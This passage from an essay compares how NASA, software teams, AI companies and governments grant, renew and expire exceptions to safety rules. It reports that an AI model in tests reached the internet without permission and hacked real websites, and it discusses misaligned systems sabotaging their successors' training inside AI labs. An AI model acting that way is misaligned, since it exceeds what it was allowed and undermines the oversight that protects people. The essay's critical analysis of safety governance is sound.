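Still, two of NASA's mistakes were visible before the accidents. One was to treat safe flights as strong evidence of safety. Before Challenger, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the risk of disaster had been 4% per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. The Shuttle flew 87 safe missions between the two accidents, a run that would happen about 42% of the time even with a 1% risk per flight. Such records can rule out a very high risk, but they can't show that a risk is small enough to accept.

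The other mistake was to keep a limit after the calculation behind it had failed. Engineers had predicted at most 0.070 inches of erosion in the nozzle joint and then measured 0.171. That was a reason to doubt the method, even though the flight had landed safely. A team can apply this test without hindsight if it writes down in advance which result would end the exception. A team that learns from experience can tighten the limit after a bad result as well as loosen it.

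### Suppressions in software

Suppressions also pile up, though each is a much smaller exception than a Shuttle waiver. A programmer can add one in seconds, often without asking anyone, and an AI agent can add one even faster.

*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects, an average of 160 per project. The number in a project tended to keep growing. About half of the suppressions studied (50.8%) had no effect on any warning, which can happen if someone rewrites the code or updates the checking tool and leaves the suppression in place.

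Hu and colleagues warn that a useless suppression can hide a future warning. Suppose the motor controller's programmer uses a comment to suppress a warning about a pointer conversion, and the team later replaces the conversion with the chip supplier's function but leaves the comment in place. If somebody then adds a dangerous conversion on the same line, the tool will not report it, even though nobody decided to allow it.

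Programmers' reasons matter too, since suppressing a false alarm is not an exception. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) examined 1,425 open-source Java projects that used the checking tool FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs. They found that false alarms accounted for only a small share of suppressions, and that many suppressions left technical debt, meaning known shortcomings that somebody will have to deal with later. Hu and colleagues, however, list false alarms among the common reasons, along with badly configured tools and misleading messages. The studies looked at different tools and languages, so both results may be right. To find out how many of its own suppressions are exceptions, a team will have to read a sample of them.

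NASA needed two years to find its obsolete Shuttle waivers. Software teams can find useless suppressions much more easily, by running the checker with suppressions turned off and seeing which warnings come back. Some tools detect them automatically. Pylint, a checker for Python, can report suppressions that have no effect, and Rust lets programmers mark a warning as expected, so that the compiler issues a warning if the expected one does not appear.

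But these tools detect only when a warning no longer occurs, not when the reason for an exception no longer applies. If the team in MISRA's sample record had a faster compiler, it would no longer need its deviation, but the tools wouldn't flag the suppression as unused because the code would still trigger the warning.

### The arithmetic of expiry

An end date is the obvious remedy. Suppose an organisation grants *a* new waivers a month and each lasts *T* months. For the first *T* months none of them expire, so the number of open waivers grows by *a* every month. After that, *a* waivers expire each month while *a* new ones begin, and the number stays at

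*a* × *T*.

If an organisation grants five waivers a month and each expires after a year, the number of open waivers will level off at 60. If waivers never expire, it will reach 180 after three years and keep rising by 60 a year.

This assumes that waivers really end. If people can renew them, let *r* be the share they renew at each expiry. The average waiver then lasts *T*(1 + *r* + *r*² + ...), which equals *T*/(1 − *r*), and the number of open waivers eventually settles at *aT*/(1 − *r*). For five new waivers a month and a one-year limit:

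| Share renewed each time | Open after three years | Open in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 105 | 120 |
| 80% | 146 | 300 |
| 90% | 163 | 600 |
| 100% | 180 | no ceiling |

At a renewal rate of 90%, the limit makes little difference in the first three years. It also creates a lot of work, because with 600 open waivers, 50 expire every month, ten times the number of new requests. An approver with that many renewals will be tempted to sign them without much thought, which pushes the renewal rate up further.

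The launch constraint shows how repeated renewals can defeat even a very short limit. Each waiver lasted for one flight, and Mulloy granted another every time. He also set the constraint, judged the new data and decided whether to fly. A renewal is useful only if it involves a fresh review. The person asking should have to show that each of the original assumptions still holds, and someone else, such as the independent technical authority that NASA later created, should decide. If nobody makes the case, the waiver should lapse.

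Reviews take time, so not every exception can have a one-year limit. To review all 3,233 of the Shuttle's critical waivers every year, NASA would have had to review about 62 a week. It makes more sense to give short limits to exceptions that are dangerous or depend on things that change quickly, and longer limits to the rest. Some exceptions should end when a specific event happens, such as a move to a new processor, regardless of the date.

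The organisation also has to decide what happens when a waiver expires. A software team can set its tools to reject the next build, and someone can usually fix the code or ask for a renewal within days. When a waiver for a booster joint expires, the alternative to renewal may be grounding the fleet for years, so managers will be under great pressure to renew. The expiry date is more believable if a repair is already under way with a date and a budget. NASA was working on repairs before both accidents, but it did not hurry to finish them because it had classed neither problem as urgent.

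### Signs that a rule is losing force

A manager can't reread every exception, but a few numbers can show where to look.

| Measure | Possible warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open exceptions to each rule | The number keeps rising | The project is growing |
| Time since the last full review | Many exceptions have gone years without one | Nothing relevant has changed |
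| Renewal rate | People renew nearly everything | The hardware makes the exception necessary |
| Refusal rate | The approver never refuses | Weak requests are withdrawn early |
| Repeated requests | The same reason comes up again and again | The rule does not fit a common case |

The number of open exceptions is informative only alongside the number of times the rule applied. Forty exceptions is a much higher rate if the rule covers 50 lines of code than if it covers 100,000. NASA failed to make a similar comparison the night before Challenger's launch. Managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The full record, including flights without damage, showed only three incidents in 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, but damage on all four flights at 63°F or colder, and Challenger's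 joints were at about 31°F.

Waiver counts are more useful for tracking trends within one organisation than for comparing organisations, which may count differently. At NASA, a single type of problem could produce hundreds of waivers, while MISRA lets one deviation record cover hundreds of lines of code. A team could halve its count by merging records without fixing anything.

A low refusal rate is hard to interpret when there are few requests. An approver who refuses 5% of requests on average has a 13% chance of approving 40 in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of approving 100 in a row. After a long run of approvals, a second reviewer could look at a random sample of the requests without knowing what the approver decided. If the second reviewer would have refused several, the approver has probably stopped reading carefully.

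Any of these measures can also become a target. When Marshall pushed to close old problems, for example, it was easier to close the O-ring problem on paper than to solve it. An organisation that tracks the age of its exceptions should therefore also record whether each one ended because somebody fixed the problem, removed the part, changed the rule or just closed the entry.

Repeated requests may mean that the rule needs rewriting. If 80 of 100 requests to break the pointer rule are for fixed hardware addresses, the team is spending most of its time approving something it has already decided to allow. A deviation permit would save some of that work, and a better rule would save nearly all of it. But changing the rule would cut the number of exceptions from 100 to 20 without any change to the code, and anyone who saw only the new number might think that programmers had become more careful.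 The team should keep the old count and the old text of the rule so that a later reviewer can see that the rule changed.

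## Exceptions and rule changes in AI companies' safety policies

Anthropic keeps the old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on its website, with a log of the changes, so anyone can compare them. This is useful because the policy has no general procedure for approving exceptions in advance. When a rule becomes hard to follow, the company can interpret it, depart from it and report that afterwards, rewrite it, or hold back the model.

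### Who decides at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on 2 December. It makes one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for putting the policy into practice. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts and receives reports of rule-breaking. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Lawrence Mulloy, who waived his own launch constraint at NASA, had a similar mix of duties.

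An interpretation that a rule doesn't cover a case can have the same effect as a waiver. The policy doesn't require the officer to write the interpretation down, so a later reviewer may find no record of it.

A case from November 2026 shows how much can depend on this. Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. The company must get an outside review of the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross that threshold if the company sees, or expects, AI progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

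According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in a 10 November filing that it had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the future models it expected. A document dated one day earlier gave the company's view, held with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Both statements can be true. But if the company has met the threshold and none of its models has, it isn't clear whether the next Risk Report needs an outside review, and the officer has the power to decide.

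Anthropic staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously or not, to the officer or to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. Complaints about the officer go to at least one Board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports, document its findings and protect the person who reported. The Board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and is told promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic may make even these serious reports public but doesn't have to.

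In March 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its separate policy on these reports, which lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. An employee can therefore ask before acting, but the answer is not an approved exception with a reason and an end date. The policy has only one sentence about exceptions to its own rules, and that sentence refers to a form.

The rules for Risk Reports come closest to a deviation procedure. Once Anthropic has described a protection in a report, it must either keep to the description or track any noteworthy departures, disclose them, generally in the next report, and explain how they affected the overall risk. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so the public may not learn of a departure until half a year later. Unlike MISRA's procedure, this rule doesn't require anyone to approve the departure first.

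Changing the policy requires more approval than departing from it. The chief executive and the officer propose a change, and the Board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first see a change when it is already in force.

About once a year, Anthropic must also pay an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could catch a missing approval or a late report, but would not judge whether the decisions were sensible. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the findings.

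### What outsiders and the Risk Reports have found

METR's published outside reviews are about substance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. For example, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

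METR reviewed two sections of the next report, which came out in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

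METR had much more access for the second review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for automated research by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in any such estimate, so the answer depended on judgment. A company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold has an interest in the result.

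The August report also disclosed a much bigger failure than being three days late. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to the models without these classifiers, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

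The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of their warnings (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). This helps explain how the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations it had kept. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 conversations, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It also raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

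One setting in effect exempted 50,000 people, and Anthropic didn't notice. A reporting system can't help in such a case, because employees can report only what they know about. A register of every place where the classifiers were off, like the list of locations that MISRA requires for deviations, would have given someone a reason to ask why they were off here.

The blogger thezvi gives another example in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one set of tests, an AI model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Thezvi had expected mistakes at least this bad, but was surprised that Anthropic disclosed so many of them. A company that disclosed fewer of its mistakes might look more compliant.

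### A deviation record for the three late days

Anthropic's 2024 tests finished three days after the three-month limit. They suit a MISRA-style record because the facts are simple. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

| Entry | What Anthropic disclosed | What a full record might have added |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A three-month limit between rounds of testing | The clause, and the exact date on which the three months ended |
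| Circumstances | The latest round finished three days late | The models affected |
| Reason | Extra time produced better tests | Why the team could not have started sooner |
| Risk | Minimal | How much the models could have improved in three days |
| Precaution | None | No new release or further training of these models until the tests finish |
| Approver | None named | The Responsible Scaling Officer and a director with no role in the release |
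| End date | None, since the tests had already finished | Seven days after the limit, with no renewal |

A record like this would have taken perhaps an hour to write. The precaution is the most useful entry, because a delay in testing matters much less if the models don't change in the meantime. The record should also have included the assumptions behind the exception. For example, if early results had come close to a danger threshold, the team should have stopped and told the approver, even if the exception had days left.

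Anthropic disclosed three other shortfalls at the same time. It had replaced some tests of its models' ability to work alone without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show the sixfold safety margin the policy called for between current models and dangerous ones.

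Anthropic started to track gaps like the missing techniques so that it could avoid them. It addressed the other three shortfalls, including the late tests, at least partly by changing the policy's text. It lengthened the testing interval to six months, cleared up the ambiguity about replacing tests, and replaced the sixfold margin with more general requirements.

One reading is that Anthropic learned from experience. It found that the three-month limit had pushed its teams to test often instead of improving their methods. It also admitted that nobody could yet predict the sixfold margin with confidence. A rule that requires a number nobody can measure encourages people to make one up. Even with the longer interval, a fourfold increase, by Anthropic's measure, in the computing power behind a model still required new tests, however recent the last ones were.

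The other reading is that Anthropic changed the rules to fit what it had done. The new limit gave the teams about 91 more days, when they had needed about three. It also cut the minimum number of test rounds from four a year to two. A two-week grace period, with a written reason required, would have covered the late tests.

Anthropic's reason for allowing more time is believable, but it doesn't explain why the interval had to double. The company could have supported the change by showing that longer rounds of testing found abilities that shorter ones had missed. Without such evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the old interval was too short or Anthropic lengthened it because it had missed a deadline. Anthropic may not be able to tell either, since people who have just missed a deadline easily come to believe it was too short.

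Anthropic now has a rule against this kind of change, but it applies only to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals. The company says it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't reach it. It also keeps the original wording of old goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, lists the February 2026 goal of finding more ways around Anthropic's classifiers than all the participants in its bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders to report weaknesses), along with the original deadline of 1 January 2027 and the date Anthropic met the goal, 6 October 2026. It would be worth Anthropic making the same promise about the policy itself.

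### Leaving out insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic reduced the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. ASL-3 is a set of stricter protections that the company put into use that same month, partly to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. That range already excluded highly skilled insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to anyone inside the company whom a state had recruited or coerced.

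Anthropic made the change in a footnote and called it a minor revision, but it gave reasons. The standard was mainly about chemical and biological weapons, where the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, than through theft. Few employees would be able to steal a model, so in its view they made little difference to the risk.

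This change exempts Anthropic from having to defend against a class of attackers. The timing is suspicious, because a company that weakens a standard in the month it has to meet it may have found that it could not comply. But keeping the stricter text and falsely claiming to meet it would have been worse. Anthropic published the change and its argument for it, so critics could respond to both.

The exemption has no end date or stated condition for ending it, although its justification depends on what a stolen model could do. As models improve, a stolen copy becomes more dangerous in the hands of a capable government. Anthropic itself recommends that, once AI can automate research, the AI industry should protect even against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

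Anthropic says it reached that point in November 2026. Three months earlier, according to ai.rud.is, its security measures were still not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and Anthropic said that no other leading developer could stop them either. If the May 2025 exemption had been set to expire when Anthropic met the threshold for automated research, the company would now have to renew it or explain what had replaced it. Its policy does call for logging all critical AI development in this new situation and using AI to look for suspicious behavior by people and AI systems.

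### Version 3.0: from requirement to recommendation

The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved some of its former requirements to the second list, and writes of the items on that list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

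This resembles demoting a required rule to advice, which MISRA forbids projects to do themselves. MISRA can demote its own rules, however, and Anthropic both wrote the policy and has to follow it. Anyone who reads the document can see the recommendations' new status, but someone who hears only that Anthropic complies with its Responsible Scaling Policy may not realise that compliance now requires less.

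Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, it had expected its thresholds to give clear answers, but several models came close to one and nobody could tell whether they had crossed it. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, Anthropic cites a RAND study that found the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

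These reasons rest on a collective-action argument that a promise to stop alone could make the world less safe. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models and its influence over the rest of the industry.

The argument's weakness is that every company can use it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that five companies each add a 1% chance of catastrophe. If all five continue, the total is about 4.9%, yet each can truthfully say that stopping would leave most of the danger in place. Anthropic responds by pushing for laws and setting an example, and says it would accept stricter limits if others did too. This is a reasonable position for a company that can't control its rivals, but it doesn't reduce the risk until someone else acts.

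The uncertainty about thresholds is a weaker reason for the change. Anthropic says it applied the stricter protections when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it could follow the old rule despite the uncertainty. But the uncertainty weakened its case that other companies and governments should do the same.

Anthropic also made the change before it had to, writing that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. Announcing in advance that it would not keep the promise was more honest than breaking it later. But a promise to stop is useful mainly because it still applies when stopping becomes hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that moment approached.

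Changing a policy is different from violating it. The current version of Anthropic's policy still contains rules that the company could clearly break, for example by retaliating against an employee who reported a violation. But other companies and the public may have relied on the old promise, and losing it affects them the same way whether Anthropic changed the rule or broke it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, gives a mixed assessment of the policy. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It values the new Risk Reports and Roadmap but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without putting enough in their place.

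Thezvi's sharper criticism is about how AI companies treat thresholds in general. Thezvi expects a company to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if a threshold had been crossed if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed one. Thezvi accepts that a company must sometimes be able to relax its rules, since otherwise it would never write strict ones. But thezvi thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher when an event is about to trigger the rule, and that companies should sometimes keep following a rule they have come to think is silly.

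Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a partial test of this prediction. The company revised the wording in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the date the August Risk Report applied to. The July change made the threshold harder to cross by excluding cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. METR then found it plausible that the company had crossed even the revised threshold by 15 July.

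But in November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on expectations and without waiting for proof. A company determined to avoid its own rule would not have done that. The admission also had less serious consequences than it once would have. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold triggers Anthropic's own plans, but the strictest security measures are only recommendations. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, and Anthropic said that it was still "evaluating the implications".

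### When a rival is less careful

Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations that depend on its competitors. If it is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

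Neither promise applies to the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic admits that it often won't know which situation it is in. If it can't get clear evidence about its rivals, it has no duty to wait. This puts the burden of proof on those who argue for caution, as NASA's managers did during Columbia's last flight.

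Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report, but the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead that depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create most of the risk anyway. When Anthropic uses this argument and judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must also compare its protections with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Of all the decisions in the policy, this one looks most like a waiver with an independent approver.

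The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower the protections it requires if another company releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, but it puts the burden of proof on OpenAI. The company must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the other company's, with information to support that claim.

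These conditions are better than those in many software waivers because they name a trigger, set a minimum and prevent secret exceptions. But the minimum depends on the rival. Suppose the rival blocks 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%. OpenAI could fall to 21% and still be more protective than the rival, so the condition about overall risk has to prevent most of the damage. To apply that condition, OpenAI would have to estimate how many dangerous users would go to the rival if blocked, and whether its own model would help them more than the rival's. That is difficult to estimate, and OpenAI would be doing it while the rival was winning customers.

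The clause also has no end date. If the rival later improves its protections, the original reason for using the clause disappears, but the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its own protections. OpenAI's leaders decide whether to use it, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Board can reverse their decision. A simple improvement would be an automatic review after three months, or as soon as the rival changes its safeguards.

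Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has no waiver clause with conditions like these. In the February 2025 edition, the company presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole field and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. The September 2025 edition requires a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, before the general release of a model that reaches one of its danger thresholds. An internal governance body has to accept the safety case. The company can use it to explain why a missing protection isn't needed, so an exception may never appear as a separate decision.

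The table compares how the three companies could go ahead with weaker protections because of a rival.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument about rivals is important | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the Board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body, which judges the safety case |
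| Record | Risk Report | Confirmation of the rival's release and an assessment of overall risk | Safety case |
| Compensating measure | None fixed, but Anthropic reports its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation | Protections must stay stronger than the rival's | None fixed |
| Expiry | None | None | None |
| Disclosure | Public report with redactions | Public acknowledgement | The company aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

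The missing expiry dates are the easiest of these gaps to close. All three companies argue that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, which is also a good reason not to grant exceptions with no end date.

### Delay instead of a waiver

A company that can't yet meet a safety rule can also wait until it does. For NASA, waiting would have meant grounding the Shuttle, but an AI company that holds back a new model can keep selling the old ones. The main drawback is that rivals may catch up.

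Anthropic delayed or limited several models in 2026. It kept Mythos 5 from general release until stronger safeguards were ready, because tests showed that the model was much better at cyberattacks than earlier ones. According to ai.rud.is, it then released the same model to the public with more classifiers, as Fable 5, and limited Mythos 5 to invited organisations. In August, it disclosed an even more capable system, Model 2, which it planned to use only inside the company. Safety may not have been the reason, since thezvi suggests that Model 2 might be too dangerous to release but might also be too specialised to sell.

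On 30 November 2026, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of all new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he now wants the industry to slow down, and proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

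The pause is evidence that an AI company can delay releases unilaterally despite competition. In February, Anthropic had cited competition as a reason to withdraw its commitment to stop. Nine months later, it held back new products without a promise from its rivals to do the same. The two decisions don't quite contradict each other, because pausing releases is a much smaller sacrifice than halting training, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

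The policy allows Anthropic to hold back a model in any circumstances, but version 3.4, which was still in force two days after the announcement, contained no rule that required this pause. The pause is therefore weak, because Anthropic could end it without a waiver or a vote to change the policy. A pause needs some of the same entries as a deviation record: the missing safeguards, the tests that would show they are ready, and the person who decides, who should not be responsible for sales.

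A delay also has to apply to the activity that creates the risk. Withholding a model from the public prevents strangers from misusing it. But Anthropic's policy says that, in the near term, the danger of sabotage by a misaligned AI system is greatest inside AI companies, where the system could influence how its successors are trained and tested. If Anthropic withholds a model from customers but uses it to run thousands of internal research agents, the risks from sabotage and automated research may grow during the delay.

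Anthropic reviews models before it uses them internally. For Model 2, it started with a limited deployment in places with better controls. But according to thezvi, this review was much shorter than the one before a public release and relied mostly on tests of earlier versions of the model. If a delay is meant to reduce the danger from sabotage or automated research, the longer review should come before the company's own staff and agents start using the model.

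## Waivers written into AI law and government policy

An AI company can usually decide when to depart from its own safety policy. Governments have written exceptions into their AI rules too, but the rules normally specify which official may grant one and who must be told. California, New York and the EU also regulate how AI companies change their own policies.

### The waiver for US federal agencies

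The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. This memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration but kept the earlier waiver process, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

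The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment, which someone who did not help develop the system must review. They must also monitor the system, train its operators, keep it under human oversight, give people a way to appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. If a system does not meet these seven minimum practices, the agency must stop using it.

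The exception is a waiver from the agency's chief AI officer, a senior official every agency must appoint. After a written risk assessment, the officer may waive one or more of the practices for a specific system on either of two grounds. The first is that following the rule would increase the overall risk to safety or rights. For example, a hospital might have to switch off a useful warning system for months while it waited for an independent review. The second is that following the rule would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This ground is much easier to interpret too broadly, since managers tend to think that their own programs are critical and that any delay is unacceptable.

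The officer can't delegate the decision. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must report the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. The officer must also keep a central list of waivers, reassess each one if the system or its context changes significantly, and certify every year that each is still valid.

This procedure is better than any in the AI companies' policies, but the person who certifies a waiver each year is the one who granted it, and no waiver has a final end date. Chief AI officers must also promote the use of AI in their agencies, so they have an interest in granting waivers. Some agencies have stricter rules. At the National Archives, the officer may grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

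Some uses need no waiver. The minimum practices do not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems. Pilot programs are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable. OMB does not say how long a pilot may last or how many users it may have, so a long pilot could become a permanent exception.

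### One waiver and many reclassifications

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set the same deadline for publishing their waiver summaries. An agency that keeps some of its AI uses secret must still publish how many of those uses have a waiver and how many requirements it has waived for each. The Department of Defense does not have to submit a list of its AI uses but must report its waivers.

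Almost no federal agencies reported waivers when FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Most did not mention waivers at all, and the article describes only one. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory for lessons learned. The department did not need this waiver, because it had classed the tool as not high-impact.

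Other systems probably needed a waiver but had none. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and monitoring procedures as still in progress. The State Department's inventory had no information on how people could appeal against its two remaining high-impact uses. The Biden-era memorandum let agencies ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. The current one doesn't offer extensions, so an agency that misses the deadline breaks the rule unless it grants a waiver or stops using the system.

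Several agencies avoided the requirements another way, by changing the system's classification. The Environmental Protection Agency moved a records management system out of the high-impact category. The Department of Energy did the same with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had 90 high-impact uses in operation, moved four others back to development or retired them.

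Some of these decisions were surely right. An office assistant that drafts emails isn't the basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and OMB wants agencies to retire systems that can't meet the rules. But reclassification gets less scrutiny than a waiver. If a use is in a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, an official who disagrees must notify the chief AI officer in writing, but OMB sees the reasoning only if it asks. The memorandum calls for public summaries of both these decisions and waivers, yet OMB's reporting instructions set a deadline only for the waivers.

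An AI system's category can also change even if the system stays the same. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, says in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM adds that human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-impact category. The distinction is sensible in principle, but an official with 300 applications to get through may adopt the AI's ranking without evaluating much, and the agency will still have a reason to call the system low-impact.

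One known waiver is therefore weak evidence that agencies are following the rules. The count is also incomplete, because the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no updates when FedScoop published its article. When FedScoop later reported on the combined federal inventory, it found that agencies varied substantially in how they disclosed high-impact uses. Judging whether the rule still has force requires counting both the waivers and the systems that left the high-impact category. NASA's software rules address this problem by having the technical authorities check each project's classification.

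### Urgent need and autonomous weapons

The US military has a separate waiver for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most such weapons twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

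These officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver can't remove the legal review, which checks whether the weapon complies with the law of war. This limit is a useful safeguard because urgency can justify skipping meetings without justifying the use of an illegal weapon.

But the directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for the waiver. If the military fields a weapon during a crisis, it may keep the weapon for decades afterward, and nothing in the waiver clause requires the review that was skipped. A time limit would be easy to add. The deputy secretary could let the weapon enter service immediately on condition that the senior officials review it within, for example, six months.

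The directive also exempts whole classes of weapons from senior review. The main example is a human-supervised system that defends a base or a crewed ship against missiles arriving too fast for people to respond. The exemption works like a deviation permit, because the Pentagon considered a common case in advance and wrote down its limits.

The directive does not require the Pentagon to tell the public about waivers. In December 2024, Congress ordered annual reports until 2029 listing which lethal autonomous weapons senior officials have approved and which have received a waiver. The reports go to the congressional defence committees, which can ask why a waiver is still in use.

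### The EU's temporary authorisation

The EU's AI Act has a narrower exception. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems did not yet apply in December 2026. Once they do, a company must complete a conformity assessment before it sells such a system. This is a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 46, the national authority that supervises the market may allow a specific system into use before the check is complete, but only for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets.

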